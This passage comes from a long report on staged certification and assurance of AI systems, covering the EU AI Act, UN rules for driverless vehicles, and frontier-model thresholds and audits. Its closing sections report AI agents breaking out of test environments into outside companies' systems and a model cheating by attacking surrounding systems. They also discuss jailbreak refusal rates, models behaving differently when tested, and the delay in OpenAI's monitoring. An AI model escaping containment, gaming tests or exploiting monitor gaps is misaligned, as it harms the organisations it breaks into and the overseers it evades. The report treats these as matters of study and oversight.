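|---|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III | A safety component in a city's traffic control system | The provider |
| Biometric uses in Annex III | Face recognition at a distance | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards |
| Products in Annex I, Section A | An insulin pump that uses AI to set the dose | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |
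| Products in Annex I, Section B | The delivery vehicle, an aircraft or a factory robot | The body responsible under the product's own law |

In the first row, a company could assess its own traffic-light software even though a fault might cause collisions. Face recognition usually needs an outside assessor, so the choice of route doesn't depend only on how many people a failure could injure.

For the insulin pump, the AI requirements become part of the medical device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate approval for them. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor by following *harmonised standards*, European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance. If the product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers may do this only if they have also applied harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all of the AI requirements.

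Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to the products in Section B. The EU intends to put equivalent requirements into the laws on cars, aircraft and machines instead. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes several kinds of aviation rules.

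### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 is the part of the Act most relevant to test order. It requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout its lifecycle (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). The Act doesn't rank the three or require a provider to finish one before starting another. Accuracy and robustness together roughly match dependability testing, and cybersecurity matches security validation.

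The paragraph on cybersecurity covers poisoned training data and inputs crafted to fool a model, which Mohseni and colleagues would treat as failures of dependability. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. A provider might therefore use some of the same tests for both, such as measuring how many pedestrians a network misses when parts of the image change. Rain or a dirty lens would cause the changes in a robustness test, while an attacker would choose them in a cybersecurity test.

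The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Engineers can test in any order, but they must measure the published accuracy on the version the provider sells, after any training against attacks.

Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". The operator in the first section's example, who uses a valid password to send the vehicle into a crowd, is authorised and not clearly a third party. A security team that tested only what Article 15 lists could overlook this case. A provider whose system is subject to the Act would still have to consider it under the separate duty to manage risks, which includes foreseeable misuse.

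### When a cybersecurity certificate counts

A provider can reuse some security work. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet only the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements that its certificate covers, and only if the EU has published the scheme's references in its Official Journal. The first EU scheme, EUCC, is based on Common Criteria. A certificate for the computer that installs updates might cover signature checks but not poisoned training images, so the provider would still need evidence about the images.

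The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, offers another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting them if it satisfies that law's security requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the protection Article 15 requires. The system must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, which explains this rule.

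The 2026 Omnibus hardly changed this. Lawmakers left Article 15 as it was and added a paragraph to Article 42 that repeats the rule from the Cyber Resilience Act. They said they wanted to make the connection easier to see, not to alter it. The new paragraph refers back to the original conditions, so the declaration still has to cover the AI-specific attacks, although a quick reading could suggest that any product complying with the Cyber Resilience Act automatically passes.

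The rule also doesn't help with products that the Cyber Resilience Act excludes, which include medical devices, aircraft equipment certified under EU aviation law, and vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The manufacturer of the insulin pump therefore couldn't use the rule, but the company that makes the traffic-light software probably could. For both products, the security evidence may come before or after the accuracy tests, as long as both are complete when the provider signs the declaration.

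### New dates and missing standards

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026 and that it entered into force three days later. The requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Lawmakers said they delayed the requirements mainly because standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

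The standards are still incomplete. DIN (2026), the German standards body, is collecting comments on a draft European standard for AI risk management, prEN 18228, until 11 November 2026. Until the EU has cited the final standard in the Official Journal, harmonised standards cannot cover every requirement for high-risk systems. If that were still the case in December 2027 and the Commission hadn't issued its own specifications, all providers of high-risk biometric systems would need a notified body.

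EN 18286, a standard for quality management, is further along. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes standards and also sells certification, released the British edition on 23 July 2026. Its announcement, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), advertises a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. That seems premature, because the presumption depends on the Official Journal citing the standard, and BSI's own webinar slides from two days earlier noted that this hadn't happened yet.

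| Regime | What comes first | What can run in parallel | Who decides | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Hazard analysis and operating conditions | Faults, design limits, the learned component and security | An authority in the EU, the manufacturer in the US | Standards published but voluntary; ISO/PAS 8800 is provisional |
| Aircraft | Safety assessment, then requirements for the learned component | Security and human factors | EASA or the FAA | General rules in force; ED-324/ARP6983 is a draft |
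| Machinery in the EU | Risk assessment | Other safety requirements, including protection against attack | A notified body for some learned safety functions, otherwise often the manufacturer | New regulation applies from January 2027; AI additions due by August 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Risk management and thresholds for testing | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system | In force, but high-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

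### Separate certificates from one company

Certification companies already sell assessments to customers who don't want to wait for these dates. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that BSI announced on 14 October 2026:

- *Biometric systems.* BSI reviews the technical documentation and quality management of high-risk biometric systems, following the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies.
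- *Language model applications.* BSI tests a finished application, such as a chatbot, for correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxic output and the quality of its summaries.
- *Risk management.* BSI assesses how a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product, using NIST's risk framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894.

A company doesn't need one of these assessments to get another. The delivery company could have its parcel-tracking chatbot tested for performance before or after an assessment of its risk management, or buy only one of the two. But a good result in one assessment is little evidence of a good result in the others. A chatbot could answer every test question correctly even if nobody had considered what happens when it gives a customer another person's address. Biometric Update also doesn't list resistance to attack among the measures for the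 performance tests.

The biometric assessment is a pilot and can't yet lead to formal certification under the AI Act. BSI received temporary accreditation in the Netherlands in March but still needs designation as a notified body for the Act (BSI, 2026). Until then, a provider can use the assessment only to prepare for certification. The risk management scheme ends in a certificate, but the certificate doesn't replace any assessment the law requires.

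BSI also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks whether the company has policies for AI, people responsible for them, and procedures for assessing risks, managing data and correcting problems. The company can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies the choice. The certificate applies to the organisation, or the part the auditor examined, not to a product.

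If the delivery vehicle's manufacturer held such a certificate, a customer could expect the manufacturer to have a procedure for testing each new version of the network. The auditor wouldn't have measured how many pedestrians the network misses, attacked the update link or decided whether the vehicle is safe on the streets where it drives. The certificate is also not enough to meet the AI Act's quality management requirements. According to the webinar slides (BSI, 2026), the Act requires verification and validation for each AI system, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the company's processes. The Act also requires a strategy for legal compliance, including conformity assessment, and the slides show no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001.

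Schemes like these may become easier to compare. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) presents a draft international framework for designing AI conformity assessment schemes, open for comment until 3 November 2026.

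## How can certification proceed in steps as use widens and the system changes?

A regulator can approve the delivery vehicle in steps, first for a fenced depot, then for quiet streets in daylight, and decide about the rest later. Approving it for every street at once would mean waiting for evidence about the hardest street. Each step produces evidence for the next, but also exposes more people to a vehicle whose testing isn't finished. The manufacturer will probably have retrained the network by the last step, so some of the early evidence will be about a network that is no longer in use.

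### Permission for one use in one place

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes approving a system for specific pairs of use and context, such as carrying parcels at 15 kilometres per hour inside the depot. Regulators would revise the list of permitted pairs as they learn more. The paper compares this to drug approval, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approves a drug for limited uses under close supervision, then broadens the approval as later studies and monitoring show that the drug is safe and works. A drug's molecule stays the same from one trial to the next, however, while a manufacturer may retrain a network several times.

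Engineers start by writing down four things: the system's modules, the contexts where it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations it should tolerate. For the delivery vehicle, these might be the network and the brakes, the depot and certain named streets, stopping for anyone in its path, and rain or low sun. The engineers can revise all four during any of three stages:

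1. *Early-phase testing* happens in a laboratory. Engineers check that the modules work together as intended and build a simplified model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Design changes are still cheap.
2. *Transitional testing* puts the system into the real world under tight control. Testers look for trouble on purpose, for example by sending people in dark coats across the vehicle's path at dusk while an attendant is ready to brake.
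3. *Confirmatory testing* is monitored use, with no restrictions beyond those in the certificate. It also shows whether the vehicle's idea of success matches other people's. A vehicle that always parks safely, but in front of the wheelchair ramp, is working as designed and still has the wrong design.

Engineers can go back to an earlier stage whenever they learn something. If low sun blinds the camera during a street trial, they return to the laboratory, and the regulator may remove west-facing streets from the list in the meantime. The list for the delivery vehicle might look like this:

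| Use and context | Evidence before permission |
|---|---|
| 15 km/h in a fenced depot, staff only | Simulation, replayed recordings, a remote stop that works |
| 30 km/h on quiet streets by day | 30,000 encounters without a miss, attempted attacks on the update link |
| The same streets after dark | A separate count of encounters after dark |
| The street outside a school at closing time | Its own hazard analysis and track tests with child-sized dummies |

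Twenty vehicles that each run ten hours a day and encounter two pedestrians an hour have 400 encounters a day, so they need 75 days to reach the count in the second row. The attacks in that row are added here, since Bakirtzis and colleagues have no separate step for security.

In one example, a drone delivers parcels in the same area as a ground robot. If the drone loses its radio connection, it must land where it is, possibly on the robot. The model has two unknowns, the probability p₁ of losing the connection and the probability p₂ of regaining it. If the designer assumes that they are equal, the calculation shows that the drone can complete its delivery without an incident at least 93% of the time. If trials then show that they differ, the designer reruns the calculation with separate values.

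The result might be a rule that the drone can fly only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb could meet this limit, while a city full of concrete would need more signal towers or a drone with a better radio. The designer could also let the drone land only on rooftops, away from the robot. That works for any values of p₁ and p₂, but the drone may have to wait on a roof for so long that the designer would then need to model its battery.

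This shows how a certificate can depend on a quantity measurable in each district. It doesn't show that the method works for a real vehicle, because the calculation concerns a simplified grid of street crossings, and 93% is far from the limits in aviation. Bakirtzis and colleagues also don't specify how much evidence should move a system from one stage to the next, or who decides.

### The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

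United Nations rules go further by combining several kinds of evidence, often called *pillars*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a safety management system for the manufacturer; virtual, track and real-world tests; a safety case; and monitoring after deployment.

For the delivery vehicle, auditors would examine how the company finds hazards and controls updates. Engineers would simulate thousands of crossings, including ones too dangerous to stage. On a track, they would move a dummy into the vehicle's path, both to test the vehicle and to check whether the simulated stopping distances were right. A drive in town would then show how the vehicle handles ordinary traffic. After approval, the company would keep reporting how the vehicle performs.

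Assessors judge the test results together. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a paragraph under which they check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case. Tests with children running into the street can't be done on public roads, so the simulator and the track must cover that situation, and the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible. The post also quotes a requirement for metrics and targets to determine "reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD is the operational design domain). The manufacturer has to explain its targets, but none of the quoted paragraphs gives a number. Foretellix adds that miles driven don't count as evidence under the rules, but the paragraphs it quotes don't go that far.

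Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the January draft, likewise finds that the draft relies on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that the general standard is that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. A developer could hardly show this for deaths through test driving alone, since Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 300 million miles.

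The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. It held two votes on identical texts, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report carried by CTV News. Countries in a 1958 agreement, including Japan, Britain and EU members, adopted the text now known as UN Regulation No. 185. A vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, under which countries do not recognise each other's approvals. China has told the UN working party that its national rules will add more detailed provisions.

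The rules aren't in force yet. WAM reported in June that they would take effect in about a month, but the working party's secretary told AFP he expected January 2027, the date Foretellix also gives for Regulation 185. For the forum's November 2026 session, GlobalAutoRegs lists a document on how to interpret the requirements. Until authorities have used it, two of them could reasonably disagree about how much coverage is enough, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient one would in effect decide for both. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but regards them as the start of a framework, not as proof that the technology works.

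### Testers, attackers and ordinary users

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which began in 2024, varies who tests or uses an application rather than where it is used. In *model testing*, testers check whether the application does what its developer claims. In *red teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, ordinary people use it for ordinary purposes. These correspond roughly to dependability testing, security validation and observation of the system in use, so ARIA is one of the government programmes closest to the sequence proposed for staged assurance.

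The pilot, ARIA 0.1, gave applications built on language models three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with particular needs, and helping travellers find their way and choose what to see. The first task stands in for any application that has to protect confidential information. Leaking a plot does little harm, so NIST could let members of the public try the application without much risk to them.

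ARIA measures applications but doesn't approve them. NIST ran the pilot to try out the evaluation, including an index that combines reviewers' notes on the conversations with testers' impressions. A regulator who wanted to use ARIA for certification would need a pass mark and many more conversations. If an application leaked no endings in a hundred conversations, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that it leaks them in at most 3% of conversations.

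*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* describes three phases of assurance for US defence systems. In the first, developers write the claims they will have to support and a plan for the system's whole life, including what they will monitor and what would trigger a reassessment. In the second, they assess the system, fix the problems they find and reassess it until the people responsible accept the assurance case. In the third, they keep the case valid while the system is in use. Acceptance depends on this third phase, so a system is no longer assured if its operator stops monitoring it, even if the system hasn't changed.

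The framework also gives a reason to review security and safety evidence together. A security team might test a robot's software for known vulnerabilities but never try a doctored camera image. A safety board might confirm that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable without knowing that such an image could make it swerve. The robot would pass both reviews. The framework organises this work but leaves each programme to choose its methods and the level of risk it will accept.

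### What a change to the model does to a certificate

When the manufacturer retrains the network, it is hard to decide how much of the old test report still applies to the vehicle on the street. Voiding every certificate after any change would discourage manufacturers from fixing known faults, but ignoring small changes would be unsafe because a few new training images can alter every weight.

The FDA can authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance on AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a plan with the original application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes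 without applying again.

If driverless vehicles had such plans, the delivery company's plan might allow it to retrain its network on new images from the streets already approved. The procedure would specify who checks the labels, require 30,000 new encounters without a miss, and describe how to return to the old network if the new one does badly. The plan would not cover night driving. The regulator would in effect approve a test in advance instead of a network, which is reasonable if the test is good and someone checks that the company carries it out.

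Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. A change after sale is substantial if the provider hadn't planned for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system takes over the provider's duties.

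The provider of the traffic-light software from the previous section assesses it without an outside body. Planned retraining on images from the same junctions shouldn't need a new assessment, but using the software to clear a path for ambulances probably would. The provider both writes the list of permitted changes and judges whether a change fits it, whereas in the FDA's scheme an outside agency reads the list before the first sale.

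The Act mostly leaves road vehicles to other laws. For these vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for determining, before they release a software update, whether it affects anything an authority has approved.

### Measuring the distance from what was approved

A system can also move away from its certificate when nobody has updated it. Eide and Holt address this in ARC-2, their extension of the three approvals for robots. They treat the certified state as a region, B, which covers the robot's behaviour and the conditions in which assessors tested it. If S(t) is the state at time t, the distance from the certificate is

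Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

which is zero while the robot stays inside the region. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can calculate this as a single number. Operators would watch a set of indirect signs in four groups: changes in the model, in the robot's tested abilities, in how it performs its tasks, and in its surroundings.

If one of the first three drifts too far, the robot's permission shrinks automatically. The strange reading has to recur, or someone has to confirm that it was genuine, because a faulty sensor would almost certainly produce one over several years. If one were enough, the robot would gradually lose all its permissions. A confirmed failure becomes a compulsory scenario the next time assessors certify the robot. Widening the permission is deliberately harder and always needs a person's agreement, since a robot's scores may have improved only because its tasks got easier.

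A robot that loses its permission while lifting a patient has to put the patient down first, so withdrawing permission is not the same as cutting the power. ARC-2 also lets a suspended robot regain permission. A person first confirms its actions one by one, and then it goes through a supervised trial and an audit. If robots could not regain permission, operators would have a reason to hide problems.

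When the surroundings drift, ARC-2 calls for recertification or a revised operational design domain rather than a reduction in what the robot is permitted to do, because the robot itself hasn't got worse. This seems to identify the cause correctly but understate the urgency. When December's darker evenings put the unchanged network four times over its limit, the vehicle should stay off dark streets until someone has finished the review.

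Monitoring gives attackers another target, since false signals could hide a real change or stop a whole fleet. Eide and Holt say they have no trial data and can't offer tested thresholds.

### A retrained detector

Suppose the delivery vehicle is permitted to drive on quiet streets by day. Electric scooters become popular there, so the manufacturer adds images of people riding them to the training data and retrains the network. The streets, camera, brakes, radar guard and update system stay the same.

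| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependability** | | |
| Miss rate | Redo | Any weight may have changed |
| Score at which the vehicle brakes | Redo | The new network may give the same person a lower score |
| Camera and brake tests | Keep | The equipment is the same |
| **Security** | | |
| Signature check on updates | Keep, unless someone has found a new flaw | Its software is the same |
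| Origin of the training images | Check the new ones | An attacker could have planted some |
| Attacks on the network | Redo | Old attacks may fail and new ones may work |
| **Safety** | | |
| Hazard analysis | Review | Scooters are faster than walkers and may need more stopping distance |
| The guard's program | Keep | Nobody has altered it |
| Network and guard together | Redo | The network now misses different people |
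| Certification decision | Renew | It relied on the old results |

The last test of the two together is easy to forget. Suppose the old network missed 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the radar failed to register one in five of those people. The new network misses only 1 in 20,000, but they are mostly people whom radar also detects poorly, and the radar fails to register half of them. The share of pedestrians whom both miss goes from

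10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

The network is twice as good and the vehicle is a quarter worse. A certificate for the network alone would record an improvement.

Each step comes before the steps that depend on it. The safety team looks at the change first, to see whether scooters create a new hazard. The security team checks the new images before anyone trains the network on them, then attacks the trained network before the long count begins, in case the network needs retraining. The count, the tests with the radar, and the decision follow in that order.

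A large fleet can quickly collect 30,000 new encounters for every update. The new network can run on each vehicle while the old one controls it. A thousand vehicles have 20,000 encounters a day, so collection takes a day and a half, although a longer period would include more kinds of weather. Someone must still establish who was actually on the street. If people review only the recordings on which the two networks disagree, they will not find the pedestrians whom both missed.

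Engineers can also replay old test recordings that they never used for training. But if they build 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is as high as

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the versions pass or fail independently. A company that releases whichever version passed has mostly selected for luck, so the chosen version needs recordings that played no part in the choice.

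### Bystanders, rare failures and the pressure to expand

The comparison with drugs is weakest on consent. People who join a drug trial agree to the risk and may benefit from the drug, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a partly tested delivery vehicle hasn't agreed to the risk and may never use the delivery service.

Defenders can answer that careful trials keep the risk small. Suppose an attendant prevents nine in ten of the collisions the network would cause, one missed person in ten can't get out of the way, and the trial stops at the first miss. The chance that it injures someone is then at most

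0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

no matter how bad the network is. This only works if somebody notices the first miss and the attendant is paying attention. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had an operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at a phone.

A small pilot is also poor at finding rare failures. Five vehicles have about 1,000 encounters in ten days, and a network that misses ten times as often as the limit allows has a 37% chance of getting through those without a miss. Unusual situations are even harder to catch. If a carnival parade crosses a vehicle's route once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of a thousand vehicles will meet one every ten days, but the 15,000-hour trial that produced 30,000 encounters had only a 14% chance of including one.

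But with a single approval, the regulator would know no more about parades, and the whole fleet would be on the streets from the first day. Transitional testing also depends less on luck, because testers can stage a parade if they think of it. Situations they don't think of will turn up in service, and a small fleet at least limits how many people are nearby when they do.

That advantage disappears if the fleet grows faster than the evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, 15,000 hours without a failure give only a 50% chance of another 15,000 without one. A fleet of a thousand vehicles drives that many hours in a day and a half. Companies still have strong reasons to expand. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by CTV News, China and the United States had 8,000 robotaxis between them in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. The agency expects between 700,000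 and three million in major cities by 2035.

California issues separate permits for self-driving cars for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service. In August 2023 the state let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers at any hour throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later.

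The state was able to withdraw the permission quickly, which is an argument for stepwise approval, but it acted only after the injury. It also accused Cruise of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. Monitoring in service depends on regulators receiving complete and accurate data. The recorder that the UN rules require in every driverless vehicle should help, provided that authorities can read it without asking the manufacturer.

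## How are general-purpose AI models assured when their uses are not fixed?

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose language model, so a regulator cannot approve the model use by use, as it can approve the delivery vehicle street by street. The delivery company might use a model to answer questions about parcels, while other customers use the same one to write software, summarise medical notes or look for security flaws. Without a stated use to analyse for hazards, developers start from what the model can do.

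### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* describes an ability that would create a severe risk without stronger safeguards, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, compares the policies of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these developers set thresholds and check them against test results. In an earlier edition covering three policies, METR found that developers typically test models during training, before deployment and after it. Those policies also set conditions for halting work if the safeguards can't manage the risk.

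OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its thresholds in December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High, if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help;
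- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

A threshold resembles a severity class in aviation in that a worse possible outcome calls for more protection. But aviation also limits the probability of a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to one in a billion per flight hour. The Critical threshold sets no limit on the probability of harm, so a developer whose model crosses it knows that it needs stronger safeguards but not how strong they must be.

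Showing that a model is below a threshold is also hard. If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at building an exploit, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds in at most 1% of attempts. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and better instructions or tools could raise the rate. This is a good reason to strengthen safeguards as soon as tests can no longer rule out the ability.

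Crossing a threshold changes the argument a developer has to make. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. For a model below every threshold, the developer needs only to argue inability. In safety-case sketches from 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, imagined a model for which that argument had failed. Tests couldn't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe or deliberately do badly on tests.

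*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic AI risk, objects that developers can only watch for dangers they have thought of. OpenAI has already had this problem on a small scale. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that had been through the usual tests but failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring before restoring access. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its benefits. That is closer to a conventional safety target, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate this total risk for a model with unlimited uses.

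### Four levels of audit

A capability test covers only the version of the model that the testers received. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors examine the whole company instead. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI products and could gain from more auditing.

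| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Auditors would notice glaring problems but rely heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, interviews with staff | Months | They would probably detect negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
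| AAL-3, high | All models, and any process or decision | Several years | They would detect most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing, and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The conclusions hold even if the company tries hard to deceive them | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

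They grade the audit because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the company. The auditors may have examined the safest product while staff used a riskier model internally. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out the same work when a program splits it into small steps. A company can also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

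An AAL describes how deeply the auditors looked, unlike aviation's software levels, which set how much the developer must do. Auditors could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. The nearest conventional equivalent is the Common Criteria evaluation level, and customers could easily misread a higher level on either scale as a sign of a safer product.

A regulator could tie AALs to capability thresholds, for example by requiring AAL-2 for a model at OpenAI's High threshold and AAL-3 for one at Critical. Brundage and colleagues leave that choice open, though they suggest higher levels where the risks are more worrying or a company has strong reasons to cut corners. OpenAI released a model at the Critical level in September 2026, before anyone could have audited it at AAL-3, so the model could not have met such a requirement at release.

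Auditors also need rules to judge the company against. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues find that the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the laws in California and New York fully cover only information security.

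Third-party assurance is simpler when a system's use is fixed. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried their method on a tool that tags business documents and another that helps allocate housing assistance. Because each tool had one job, they could list the people involved and interview them about it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't interview everyone the model might affect.

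### Containment before testing

Testing whether a model can attack computers is more dangerous than replaying street recordings through the delivery vehicle's network, which can't hurt anyone. In July 2026, AI agents taking such a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that they used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

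Developers therefore have to secure a model's test environment before they measure what the model can do. OpenAI treats this containment as security work, but by Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction it is mostly safety work, because it protects the surroundings from the system. The same break-in was a security failure for Hugging Face.

This creates a circular problem, because how strong the containment must be depends on abilities that nobody has measured yet. One solution is to assume the worst. OpenAI did this on 7 August 2026 because early tests of its next model, Astra, couldn't rule out the Critical threshold, and it applied stricter controls 25 days before it confirmed the rating. Another solution is to begin with smaller training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while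 it studied how models behaved in smaller ones.

OpenAI had also misjudged where the danger was. Before the incident, it mainly monitored internal use and the training runs it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model used tools. As with Boeing's rating of MCAS, an early judgement about risk determined how much protection came later. The new monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

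The system is still slow compared with an agent. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An attack could therefore continue for an hour after the system detects it, even if everyone meets their deadlines.

### Astra and its successor

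Astra's release followed a sequence of tests and safeguards, although OpenAI worked out some of the requirements along the way.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause Astra work that doesn't meet the new security requirements | Tests can't rule out the Critical threshold |
| 28 August | Restart the large training run | New safety and security requirements are in place |
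| 1 September | Rate Astra as Critical | Tests and expert assessments |
| 3 September | Release Astra with restricted cyber functions | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient |
| Late September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in alignment tests |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how hard it has become to test a general-purpose model. Astra scored 100% on a set of tasks that required building exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some answers had been in Astra's training data, so it assembled 20 flaws that had become public more recently. While solving these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This made the test results dangerous, so OpenAI had to protect them and warn the software's maintainers.

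OpenAI then tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through would be

1 − 0.915ⁿ

which reaches 95% at 34 requests. For Sol it takes only six. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts, so the figures don't give the chance of a successful attack. They do show why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone. It initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for people who defend systems to follow.

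To see whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks with a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. This doesn't prove that Astra would never cheat, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release as the company's first at the Critical level. OpenAI had defined the threshold, run or organised the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient. In this report's terms, the release was a company decision based on staged assurance, not a safety certification.

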